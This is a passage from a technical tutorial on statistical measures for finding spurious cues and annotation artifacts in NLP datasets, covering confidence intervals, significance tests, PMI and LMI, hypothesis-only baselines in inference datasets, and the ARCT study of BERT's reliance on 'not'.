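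Negative dependencies, in which the condition makes the outcome less likely, can dominate the results of a search for rules with high support and confidence. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) describes such a search in Covtype, a well-known benchmark dataset, where the top 197,183,686 rules were all negative dependencies.

### Sampling error

A confidence of 95.2% from 21 reviews is an exact description of those reviews. As an estimate for new reviews of the same kind, it is rough. The textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 86% to 104% for 20 of 21, which is impossible at the top. The Wilson interval behaves better with small counts:

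(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

The 95% interval for the confidence of "sadly" runs from about 77% to 99%. For "elsewhere", with 30 of 37, it runs from 66% to 90%, and for "in contrast", with 1,182 of 1,595, from 72% to 76%. "Unfortunately" in CR has 66 of 66, which gives about 94% to 100%. The confidences of "sadly" and "unfortunately" differ by nearly five points, but their intervals overlap, so the data do not show which is the better sign of a negative product review.

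These intervals assume that the examples are independent, but in some datasets they are not. Each MNLI premise comes with several hypotheses, and SST-2 often includes several phrases from the same sentence. If several of the 250 SST-2 items with "unfortunately" overlap, the effective sample size is smaller and the interval should be wider. The Wilson formula also does not correct for the bias from the minimum support of 20.

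### Testing an association against the prior

An interval for confidence does not by itself compare the marker with the prior. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard test for this. It asks how surprising the observed confidence would be if examples with the cue carried the label at some baseline rate p₀:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the confidence and n is n(m), the number of examples with the cue. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z is the observed deviation as a multiple of that size.

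For "sadly" in CR, p₀ is 0.366 and the denominator is √(0.366 × 0.634 / 21) = 0.105. The confidence exceeds the prior by 0.586, so z = 5.6. For "in contrast" in MNLI, the denominator is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 1,595) = 0.0118. The confidence exceeds the prior by 0.408, so z = 34.5.

The second z is six times the first, but "sadly" has the higher confidence and the higher lift. Because z grows with the square root of n, it depends on both the strength of an association and the amount of evidence for it. A z of 34.5 means that the association is almost certainly not due to chance, but it is a poor measure of how strong the association is.

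The value of p₀ should equal the label's share of the data. Gardner and colleagues set it to 1/3 for SNLI, which has three balanced labels. *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) applies the same test to commonsense statements, only about a fifth of which are labelled plausible, so it sets p₀ to each label's share. In MRPC, "similarly" has a z of 4.2 with the correct prior of 67.5%, and would have a z of 10.7 with the paper's 35.5%.

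Fang and colleagues also ignore words that occur fewer than 20 times. The formula assumes a count follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when n is small or p₀ is close to 0 or 1. An exact binomial calculation avoids the approximation. For "sadly", the probability of 20 or more negatives in 21 reviews at a rate of 36.6% is about 1 in 40 million, so the conclusion still holds.

### Thousands of rules at once

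DiscSense lists about 2,900 associations. If none of them were real, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 145 as significant. A minimum support count does not control this kind of error, although Agrawal and colleagues wrote that support corresponds to statistical significance. *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (2011) makes the same point about measures built from support and confidence, treating them as signs of practical importance and using separate tests for significance.

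The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 1% and 2,900 rules, each rule needs a p-value below 0.01 / 2,900, or about 3 in a million, which corresponds to a one-sided z of about 4.5. "Sadly" (5.6), "elsewhere" (6.3) and "in contrast" (34.5) pass. "Similarly" (4.2) fails, though it would pass at an overall rate of 5%, where the threshold is about 4.1.

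Even 2,900 is probably too low, because the table contains only the pairs that met the minimum support, while the search covered all the others too. With 174 markers and about 130 labels, there were about 22,600 possible pairs. That raises the threshold at 1% to about 4.9, which the three strong rows still pass.

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false discovery. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported ones, but it can still leave nothing to report. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines contrastive phrasing in NLP papers, with annotators separating "annoying" uses from legitimate ones. The researchers scored between 3,475 and 3,948 terms in each set of labels to find words associated with the annoying uses, and no term remained significant after the correction.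 They treat the highest-scoring terms as candidates to test on new labels.

Checking on new data is generally a good way to filter out chance associations, because they are unlikely to recur. *Fool Me Twice* (2021), which introduced a fact-checking dataset built through a game, compares the word pairs most predictive of false claims in training and development data. In FEVER, an older dataset of claims checked against Wikipedia, the two lists overlap heavily and include "did not" and "is only". In the new dataset, the lists do not overlap, and the top pairs look random.

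If an association appears in both halves of a dataset, it is not due to chance, but it could still come from annotators' habits, which shape both halves. Splitting CR in two would be an easy way to check the DiscSense rules with higher support, but "sadly" would have only about ten examples in each half.

### What other measures favour

Researchers who look for cues in datasets rarely publish support and confidence. They use related measures, and each ranks cues differently.

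Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of lift:

PMI(m, y) = log [P(m, y) / (P(m) P(y))] = log [P(y | m) / P(y)]

Church and Hanks popularised pointwise mutual information (PMI) in 1990 for finding associated words, such as "drink" and "coffee", as *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) recounts. PMI doesn't account for the amount of evidence. A word that occurs only once in a dataset has a confidence of 100% for the label of that example, so it gets the highest possible PMI for that label. Researchers therefore add frequency cutoffs. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), which ranks words by confidence, leaves out any that occur fewer than five times.

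Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by the joint probability:

LMI(m, y) = P(m, y) × log [P(y | m) / P(y)]

*Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset* (2021) uses LMI to identify frequent phrases associated with a label, and finds that "barack obama" is associated with fake headlines from before 2015. For phrases, the denominator of P(m, y) is the number of phrase occurrences in the dataset, so LMI values from different kinds of datasets are hard to compare.

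LMI has the opposite weakness to PMI, because a very common phrase can score highly even when it is only slightly associated with a label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that standard LMI ranks "in the" as the top word pair for contradiction in SNLI. The paper treats this pair as noise and replaces LMI with a variant that weights by the logarithm of frequency, which ranks "nobody is" first.

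The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the marker:

OR = [n(m, y) × n(not m, not y)] / [n(m, not y) × n(not m, y)]

The odds ratio handles common labels better than lift does, because odds have no ceiling. If MRPC has 4,000 pairs, the odds ratio is about 3.5 for "similarly" and 9.1 for "elsewhere". Hahsler's formula gives confidence intervals of roughly 1.9 to 6.4 for "similarly" and 4 to 21 for "elsewhere". These overlap, so "elsewhere" probably has the stronger association, but this is not certain. The odds ratio becomes infinite when a cell is empty, as it does for "unfortunately" in CR, where no positive review got the marker. Like PMI, it does not reflect the amount of data, so the interval is needed.

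Two MNLI rows have the same confidence, about 71%, but differ on the other measures. The model chose "for instance" for 250 pairs, of which 177 are neutral, and "curiously" for about 4,113 pairs, of which 2,912 are contradictions. The LMI calculation uses a dataset size of 391,000 pairs.

| Measure | for instance, neutral | curiously, contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 177 | 2,912 |
| Confidence | 70.8% | 70.8% |
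| PMI (natural logarithm) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Odds ratio | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| z | 12.6 | 51.0 |
| LMI | 0.0003 | 0.0056 |

PMI and the odds ratio score the two markers equally. "Curiously" has about 16 times the support, which makes its z about 4 times as large (the square root of 16) and its LMI about 16 times as large. These rankings are all valid, but they measure different things. Confidence, PMI and the odds ratio measure how much the marker shifts the label, z measures how strong the evidence is that the marker shifts the label at all, and LMI is closer to the marker's effect on the whole dataset.

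Gardner and colleagues found many more artifacts in SNLI than PMI rankings suggest, because their z-test accounts for how often a word occurs. SNLI's labels are balanced, so P(y) is always about 1/3 and PMI ranks words purely by confidence. A PMI cutoff therefore accepts words above a fixed confidence, whatever their frequency. With the z-test, the confidence a word needs falls as its frequency rises. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at an overall significance level of 1%, which requires a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times then needs a confidence of about 57%, but one that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%, barely above the prior.

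The words with the highest z were "for" and "to" for neutral and "there" for entailment. These words would rank too low in a list sorted by PMI for anyone to notice them. Gardner and colleagues count them as artifacts because they assume that no single word should carry information about the label in a test of language understanding. The researchers who discarded "in the" as noise would presumably discard these too. The statistics can't be used to choose between these two views, because a very common word's slight association with a label is real but nearly useless on its own for guessing the label.

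A larger dataset also makes more words statistically significant. When Gardner and colleagues repeated the test on a random 24% of the SNLI training data, far fewer words crossed the threshold, because the smaller sample gave the test less power to detect the same annotator habits. The number of "significant artifacts" is therefore a poor way to compare a dataset of 570,000 pairs with one of 4,000.

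### How much accuracy one cue can supply

A measure of association does not say how many test questions a cue can answer. Suppose that a classifier answers *y* whenever it finds the marker and uses some other method for the remaining examples. Let *c* be the marker's coverage, n(m) / N. The classifier is right on a share *p* of the covered examples, where *p* is the confidence, and on a share *b* of the others. Its accuracy is the weighted average:

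A = c·p + (1 − c)·b

If the other method alone would get a share *a* of the covered examples right, its overall accuracy is c·a + (1 − c)·b. The marker contributes c(p − a) to accuracy, which can never exceed *c*, however high the confidence.

In an invented test set of 10,000 reviews, half are negative, so always answering "positive" scores 50%. One program answers "negative" when a review contains a rare marker and "positive" otherwise. Another does the same with a common word.

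| | Rare marker | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that contain it | 50 | 3,000 |
| Negative reviews among them | 49 | 1,950 |
| Coverage *c* | 0.5% | 30% |
| Confidence *p* | 98% | 65% |
| Lift | 1.96 | 1.30 |
| Accuracy elsewhere *b* | 50.2% | 56.4% |
| Overall accuracy *A* | 50.5% | 59.0% |

The common word is wrong about a third of the time, but it adds nine points of accuracy because it occurs in many more examples than the rare marker, which is almost perfect where it occurs and adds half a point.

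The rare marker adds even less to the accuracy of a good classifier. If the classifier already gets 90% of the 50 reviews right by reading them, the marker rule adds 0.005 × (0.98 − 0.90), or 0.04 percentage points. As with the speaker reviews, you could not detect the rule from the overall score.

DiscSense's best-known rows involve rare markers. "In contrast" covers about 0.4% of MNLI, so a classifier with access to the predicted markers would gain at most about 0.17 percentage points of accuracy from that rule over random guessing among the three labels. "In turn" has a lower confidence (65.4%) but covers 2.9% of the pairs, so its rule would add about 0.9 points.

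For this reason, some researchers sort cues by frequency instead of confidence. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) studies NLI datasets whose hypotheses came from language models. It lists the words with a confidence of at least 80% for some label, ordered by frequency because frequency is a better indicator of their effect on accuracy.

Cues can also be more predictive in combination. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained naive Bayes classifiers, which combine word counts and ignore word order, on only the 1 to 50 most informative words in LLM-elicited inference datasets. A few words were enough for high accuracy without the premise. The separate gains from observed cues cannot simply be added together, because the same sentence may contain several cues.

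The sum is easier to compute for predicted markers because the model assigns exactly one to each example, so the groups do not overlap. The best accuracy available from the predicted marker alone is the sum, over all markers, of each marker's coverage times its highest confidence for any label, counting "no marker" as a marker. Sileo and colleagues print two markers per label, which is not enough to compute this sum, but anyone could compute it by running their model over a dataset and counting how often each marker occurs with each label.

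## How markers and labels come to be associated

A high lift is evidence that a marker and a label are associated, but it does not explain why. The marker's meaning may suit the label, the texts may come from a genre that uses the marker in a particular way, or people asked to write sentences for the dataset may have reused the same few words. Some researchers also use the marker to define the label. In the Discovery corpus, the label is the marker that was removed from the text, and in the sentiment training data of Ein-Dor and colleagues, a sentence that opens with a word such as "sadly" counts as negative.

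The reason a marker is associated with a label affects how well the association carries over to new data. An association based on a crowd worker's habits, unlike one based on the marker's meaning, may disappear in text that wasn't written for a dataset.

### Meaning

"Sadly", like "unfortunately", expresses regret. Customers mostly regret things that went wrong, so the word appears mainly in complaints. It can also appear in a favorable review, as in the invented one by a customer who regretted waiting a year to buy a speaker.

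Gardner and colleagues discuss the same effect with "amazing" in film reviews. A review that contains the word is probably positive, because people mostly use it about things they like, but it can also follow a negation or be sarcastic. Li and colleagues found "instead" more often in negative reviews in SST-2, perhaps for a similar reason, since critics can use the word to introduce what a film did in place of what they had hoped for. Researchers disagree about whether such associations count as spurious.

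Meaning also links general words to entailment in natural language inference. A premise about a dog can entail a hypothesis about an animal, but not one about a poodle. Gururangan and colleagues found "animal" among the words most indicative of entailment in SNLI, and point out that such examples contain a genuine inference.

### Genre and sampling

The strength of an association also depends on which texts the dataset contains. Bayes' rule splits the odds of a label, given a marker, into two factors:

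P(y | m) / P(not y | m) = [P(m | y) / P(m | not y)] × [P(y) / P(not y)]

The odds of a label given a marker are the product of two factors. The first is how much more often writers use the marker with the label than without it, and the second is the odds of the label in the whole collection. Suppose that at each of two shops, "unfortunately" appears in 10% of negative reviews and 1% of positive ones. If half of the first shop's reviews are negative, the marker's confidence, or the share of reviews containing it that are negative, is 91%. If only a fifth of the second shop's reviews are negative, the confidence is 71%, even though customers of both shops use the word in the same way. The lift, which is the confidence divided by the overall share of negative reviews, rises from 1.8 to 3.6.

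Genre changes the first factor. A customer who writes "unfortunately" is usually talking about the product, but a film critic may be retelling the plot, as in "Unfortunately for the burglars, the boy is still at home", and go on to recommend the film. The DiscSense figures, which cover only predicted markers, show a confidence of 96% for film reviews and 100% for product reviews. This difference is consistent with a weaker link in film reviews but too small to confirm one.

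The effect of the source texts is easier to see in inference data. Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words in the hypotheses by their PMI with each label, after adding 100 to every count so that rare words could not top the lists. The five highest-ranked words were:

| Dataset | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | outdoors, least, instrument, outside, animal | tall, first, competition, sad, favorite | nobody, sleeping, no, tv, cat |
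| MNLI | some, yes, something, sometimes, various | also, because, popular, many, most | never, no, nothing, any, none |

Crowd workers wrote the SNLI and MNLI hypotheses under nearly the same instructions, yet "no" is the only word that appears for both datasets. SNLI's premises are captions of personal photographs, which explains "outdoors" and "outside". "Cat" probably signals contradiction because so many of the photographs show dogs. MNLI draws on ten genres, and its words are less tied to any one subject.

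The choice of questions can have a similar effect. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, pairs a true answer with a false one for each question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of each answer, including negation, hedging and length, without showing it the question. It distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation was the most important feature, presumably because correcting a misconception often means denying it. If the questions had been chosen differently, negation might be unrelated to truth.

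### Sentences written to order

Four of the five words associated with contradiction in MNLI are plain negations, which genre does not explain. The likely cause is the task, in which a worker reads a premise and has to write a sentence that is definitely false. Negating the premise is a quick way to do so. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* gives the example of a caption about a boy in a large pool and the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool". It also reports that every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" is a contradiction.

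Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers also used other strategies. For entailment, workers replaced "dog" with "animal", exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and men and women with people. For neutral hypotheses, they added a plausible detail that the premise neither confirms nor rules out, often a cause or a purpose. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the neutral hypothesis adds that she does so to help provide for her family. Captions rarely give the reason for what they describe, so adding one introduces the discourse marker "because".

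The instructions may have encouraged these habits. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the SNLI guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence. "Animal" and "outdoors" are both on the list for entailment. The neutral example described puppies running "to catch a stick", which is a purpose clause.

Sentence length is also a cue. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Some workers apparently just deleted words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words that appear in it, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

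No single habit accounts for much of the data. "Nobody" occurs in only 0.1% of SNLI's contradictions, and "no" in 7.6% of MNLI's. The hypothesis-only classifier described earlier, which got about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MNLI right, must have combined many weak cues. Two other kinds of classifier that saw only the hypothesis had similar accuracy.

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabelled. ESIM, an NLI model that reads both sentences, scored 92.6% on the easy part of SNLI and 71.3% on the hard part. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but examples with unusual hypotheses may also be harder for other reasons.

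### Comparing ways of making a dataset

If the writing task causes these cues, datasets made in other ways should have fewer of them. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Adam Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets and compared its accuracy with that of always choosing the most common label. The figures below are test-set accuracies, except those for MNLI, which come from the matched development set.

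| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | workers wrote them for a given label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI | workers wrote them for a given label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SICK | rules edited existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SciTail | science questions turned into statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
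| JOCI | generated automatically | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SPR | templates such as "X was sentient" | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | one word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | a pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

SNLI shows by far the largest gain, and MNLI's is about 20 points. SPR's is slightly larger than MNLI's, though nobody wrote its hypotheses to fit a given label. The network could use knowledge of the world, rather than annotators' habits, to guess that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. In FN+, wrong replacements often made the sentence ungrammatical, and the network seems to have used this as a cue. A good hypothesis-only score therefore has several possible explanations.

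A classifier can score no better than always guessing the most common label even when the dataset contains cues. On SICK, which has about 10,000 pairs and is much smaller than SNLI, the network gave every example the same label. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work that found negation highly predictive of SICK's labels, so the network may have missed that cue.

The researchers also listed "give-away" words by P(label | word), which is the confidence of an observed word. These are some of the most frequent SNLI words with high confidence:

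| Word | Label | Confidence | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| instrument | entailment | 90% | 20 |
| least | entailment | 90% | 10 |
| tall | neutral | 93% | 44 |
| because | neutral | 83% | 23 |
| sleeping | contradiction | 88% | 108 |
| Nobody | contradiction | 100% | 52 |
| alone | contradiction | 90% | 50 |
| cat | contradiction | 84% | 49 |

Three of the ten words listed for contradiction are forms of "sleep". The photographs mostly show people doing things they could not do while asleep. The words listed for MPE are much less predictive. "Sitting" has a confidence of 51% for contradiction, and few words exceed 65%.

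The 100% for "Nobody" is uncertain because it comes from only 52 occurrences, and its Wilson interval extends down to 93%. In the larger SNLI sample that Grace Proebsting and Adam Poliak used for *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, the word occurs 592 times and has a confidence of 93%.

Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, built inference examples from questions and answers, without asking anyone to write a contradiction. They joined each question to an answer, so that "Who called Taylor?" and "Liz" became "Liz called Taylor", and used wrong answers to produce sentences that do not follow from the passage. In 2,000 such pairs about film plots, the words most typical of non-entailment included no negations, and sentence length had little or no relation to the label. This is consistent with the negations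 in SNLI and MNLI coming from asking people to write contradictions, though 2,000 pairs are too few to reveal weaker cues.

### Lay and expert writers

In *IndoNLI*, Mahendra, Aji and colleagues (2021) used Indonesian sentences to test whether people with more training would avoid these habits. Their lay writers were 27 computer science students, and their experts were five of the paper's authors, each with at least seven years of experience in NLP. Everyone wrote two hypotheses per label for each premise. The experts also had to cover a range of linguistic phenomena, such as idioms or numerical reasoning, and record which ones each pair involved.

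A hypothesis-only version of XLM-R, a multilingual language model, scored 59.8% on the lay test set and 46.0% on the expert one. Always choosing the most common label would score 36.7% and 34.9%. The drop may overstate the difference between the two sets, because the model trained only on lay-written sentences and could not have learned habits peculiar to the experts.

The word counts avoid this problem because Mahendra and colleagues computed them separately for each group. *Tidak* ("not" or "no") is associated with contradiction in both groups, with a confidence of 80% in the lay data (2,319 of 2,905) and 62% in the expert data (205 of 329). *Juga* ("also") is associated with the neutral label in both, with confidences of 75% and 60%. "Also" is on the MNLI list for neutral too, so the association holds in both languages, presumably because writers use the word to add information that the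 premise lacks.

The experts weakened the cues without removing them. The study cannot show whether this was due to their training or to their different instructions. The lay writers were never asked to vary the linguistic phenomena, and asking them might have had the same effect.

### A model of biased selection

Gardner and colleagues describe the outcome of such habits with a simple model, which is not meant to describe how writers think. The model has two labels, *y* = 1 (positive) and *y* = 0 (negative). In an ideal collection, half of the texts that contain a given word, such as "amazing", are positive. A person draws a text from this collection. If it contains the word and is negative, the person rejects it with probability *r* and draws again. The person keeps every other text.

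Of the drawn texts with the word, a share of 1/2 is positive, and the person keeps them all. The other 1/2 is negative, and the person keeps a fraction 1 − *r* of those. Among the texts kept, the word's confidence for the positive label is therefore:

P(y = 1 | x) = (1/2) / [1/2 + (1 − r)/2] = 1 / (2 − r)

With *r* = 0.5, this gives 1/1.5, or about 67%. For example, if 1,000 drawn texts contain "amazing", the person keeps the 500 positive ones and 250 of the 500 negative ones, so about 67% of the 750 kept texts are positive. Drawing replacements for the rejected texts does not change the result, since the replacements go through the same process. With *r* = 0 the confidence is 50%, and as *r* approaches 1 it approaches 100%. The word's frequency cancels out, so it does not affect the result.

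More data from the same process does not reduce the bias. The observed confidence varies around 1/(2 − *r*), and its typical deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, the number of texts with the word. For *r* = 0.5, the observed confidence approaches 67% rather than 50% as *n* grows, with a typical deviation of about 4.7 percentage points at *n* = 100 and 0.5 points at *n* = 10,000.

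The model also explains why larger datasets have more significant words. With *r* = 0.1, the confidence is 52.6%, and the expected z is about 0.5 at 100 occurrences but about 5.3 at 10,000.

Gardner and colleagues note that hiring more writers may help if their habits differ and cancel out. It does not help with habits they all share, such as those they take from the example in the instructions.

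The same reasoning extends to three equally common labels. If a writer rejects the word with probability *r* for each of the two other labels, the confidence is 1/(3 − 2*r*). For *tidak* in IndoNLI, this gives an *r* of about 0.87 for the lay writers and 0.70 for the experts. These values don't identify the cause. A high *r* could reflect the meaning of the word, the genre or the instructions, and usually reflects a mixture.

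### Datasets written by language models

Many researchers now have language models write the examples that crowd workers used to write. Proebsting and Poliak tested whether this removes the artifacts, first in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) and then in the 2025 paper. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B a third of the SNLI training premises and nearly the same instructions the SNLI workers received. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses correctly labelled between 86% and 96% of the models' test examples, compared with 72% for SNLI.

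The cues are similar in kind to the human ones but much more concentrated. For each label, the table gives the most frequent word with a confidence of at least 80%, followed by its confidence and number of occurrences.

| Writer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | Humans (95%, 128) | tall (85%, 418) | sleeping (84%, 1,747) |
| Llama 2 | person (81%, 22,264) | Someone (100%, 4,092) | celebrity (92%, 2,359) |
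| Mistral 7B | There (99%, 16,707) | be (97%, 5,154) | The (81%, 38,491) |
| GPT-4 | person (85%, 11,764) | to (85%, 7,087) | swimming (92%, 16,281) |

Each model wrote about 45,000 contradictions, so roughly a third of GPT-4's contain "swimming". The phrase "swimming in a pool" alone occurs more than 10,000 times. Some discourse markers also predict the label. "Actually" has a confidence of 94% for contradiction in Llama 2's data, where it occurs 2,075 times.

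Like the crowd workers, the models may have copied from the instructions. "Someone" and "catch", both give-aways for the neutral label in Llama 2's data, appear in the prompt's example of a neutral sentence.

Pairs that contain these cues can still be labelled correctly. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. A classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses did better on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on SNLI's own (72%), which suggests that GPT-4's sentences contain many of the same cues as the crowd workers', in a stronger form. The two sets shared few words, so GPT-4 had probably not just memorised SNLI.

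Newer models still produce these associations. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, used GPT-5.2 to write inference pairs about Southeast Asian culture. In a pilot of 2,400 pairs, frequent words were associated with particular labels, and hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" with the neutral label. The researchers then banned hedges in neutral sentences, simple negation in contradictions, and words such as "always" and "only" in both. They also discarded or rewrote any pair that a word-count classifier or a strong NLI model labelled correctly.

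Word counts for the finished dataset look more balanced, but other cues remain. One rule ranks the hypotheses by word overlap with the premise, then labels the highest entailment and the lowest neutral. Its F1 score was 57% before filtering and is still 54% on the dataset's "normal" part. A similar rule based on length scores 54% on the "hard" part, which the researchers attribute to the larger share of entailments there.

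Chomphooyod and colleagues also report that two models given only the hypothesis scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33% expected from guessing. This is weak evidence that the hypotheses contain no cues, because the models had not trained on SEA-NLI's hypotheses and so could not have learned their patterns. A model that answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing would have a weighted F1 of about 17% on balanced labels, whatever cues the text contained. Training a classifier on the hypotheses, as Proebsting and Poliak did, would be a better test.

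Namjoo and colleagues found strong cues in MedHallu, a 2025 benchmark that pairs the real conclusion of a medical study with a false answer from a language model. A classifier using their six surface features had an AUC of 0.821 on MedHallu, compared with 0.641 on MNLI and 0.591 on SNLI. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. However, people wrote MedHallu's true answers and a model wrote the false ones, so the classifier may have learned to distinguish human writing from model writing.

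## Testing whether a trained model relies on a cue

In MNLI's training data, "never" and "no" appear mostly in contradictions. A model trained on it might learn to answer "contradiction" whenever either word appears, or it might learn to compare the two sentences and rely little on either word. Word counts can't distinguish these two models because they describe only the training data, and the models would have nearly the same overall test accuracy.

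To measure reliance on a cue, researchers have to change a model's input and check how its answers change. The crudest way is to hide part of every example. The most convincing way is to remove only the cue from a sentence, but this is also the hardest to do well.

### Hiding part of the input

Geirhos and colleagues use a finding about BERT and the word "not" as an example of shortcut learning. The finding comes from *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019), which hid part of the input in a test on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), part of a 2018 competition. Each ARCT item gives a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the usually unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. In the argument "it is raining, so you should take an umbrella", the warrant is that getting wet is bad.

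In one ARCT item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The model has to choose between "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", which supports the claim, and "All other search engines redirect to Google", which undermines it.

BERT's best run got 77.0% of the test items right, close to the 79.8% scored by people without training on the task. Niven and Kao found this suspicious because solving the Google item, for example, takes some knowledge of search engines and monopolies that the 1,210 training items don't supply. They looked at the items that were easy for BERT and saw that it was using cue words in the warrants, above all "not".

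They define three quantities for a cue *k* in a dataset of *n* items:

- applicability, α = the number of items in which exactly one of the two warrants contains *k*
- productivity, π = the share of those items in which the warrant with *k* is the correct one
- coverage, ξ = α / n

A cue's productivity is its confidence on the examples where it appears in only one of the two warrants. Exactly one of the two is correct, so the prior is 0.5, and a cue is worth using if its productivity is above that. Over the whole dataset, "not" has a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64.

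The accuracy that one cue can supply is A = c·p + (1 − c)·b, where c is the cue's coverage, p is its productivity, and b is the accuracy on the remaining items. A program that picks the warrant with "not" when only one has it, and otherwise guesses, would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50, or about 57%. On the test set alone, coverage is 0.77 but productivity is only 0.52, so the program would score 51.5%. With about 340 applicable items, a productivity of 52% is not distinguishable from chance.

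BERT therefore can't have reached 77% by looking for "not" alone. Niven and Kao found other, weaker cues, including "is", "do" and "are", and predictive word pairs such as "will not" and "cannot". They counted only single words and pairs, so BERT may also have used longer or subtler patterns. They also found that BERT relied on "not" less than two simpler models did, apparently because it had learned when to ignore the word.

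The cue came from how annotators wrote the warrants. According to *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues, 2020), an annotator first wrote the wrong warrant and then changed as little as possible to get the correct one. Adding or deleting a "not" is the quickest change. The paper's example changes "this does not apply to every job" to "this applies to every job", which works against the cue because it leaves the "not" in the wrong warrant. Edits in both directions would explain why the cue's productivity is 0.61 rather than something like 0.9.

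The ARCT study is useful here for its method. "Not" is a function word that negates a clause. It isn't a discourse marker, and nothing in ARCT shows that a model relied on a discourse marker.

### What the warrants alone can do

Niven and Kao retrained BERT on incomplete items. Without the claim and the reason, there is no argument to complete, so any accuracy above 50% must come from regularities in the warrants. The table gives the median and best accuracy over 20 runs, in percent, for the original test set and for the mirrored one described below.

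| What BERT saw | Original, median | Original, best | Mirrored, median | Mirrored, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2 | 77.0 | 50.5 | 53.3 |
| Warrants only | 67.5 | 71.2 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3 | 73.2 | 50.0 | 51.8 |

With the warrants alone, BERT's best run scored 71.2%, only six points below its best with the full input. Niven and Kao account for this gap by adding the four points gained from including the reason to the two gained from including the claim, and conclude that cues explain all of BERT's performance. The sum is unreliable because it combines the best runs of separately trained models, and a single run's accuracy on 444 test items has a standard error of about two points. Median accuracy, by contrast, falls when the reason or the claim is added, probably because BERT often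 failed to train on so small a dataset, as it did in 5 of the 20 runs with the full input.

The mirrored test set gives much better evidence. Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. For example, when the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly" and the reason stays the same, the correct warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to Google. Because each warrant is right in one copy and wrong in the other, a model that ignores the claim picks the same warrant both times and gets one of the two items right, whatever cues it has learned.

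Models that never saw the claim were therefore bound to score 50%. The model with full input could have done better by noticing that the claim had changed, but it averaged 50.4%, with a best run of 53.3%. This result shows that BERT, after training on the original items, made almost no successful use of the claim.

Niven and Kao go further, writing that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair summary for this model and training set, but BERT might still have learned the task from better data, because the original items did little to train it to use the claim. When Niven and Kao also trained it on mirrored items, it beat chance, which they attribute to cues that combine claims and warrants.

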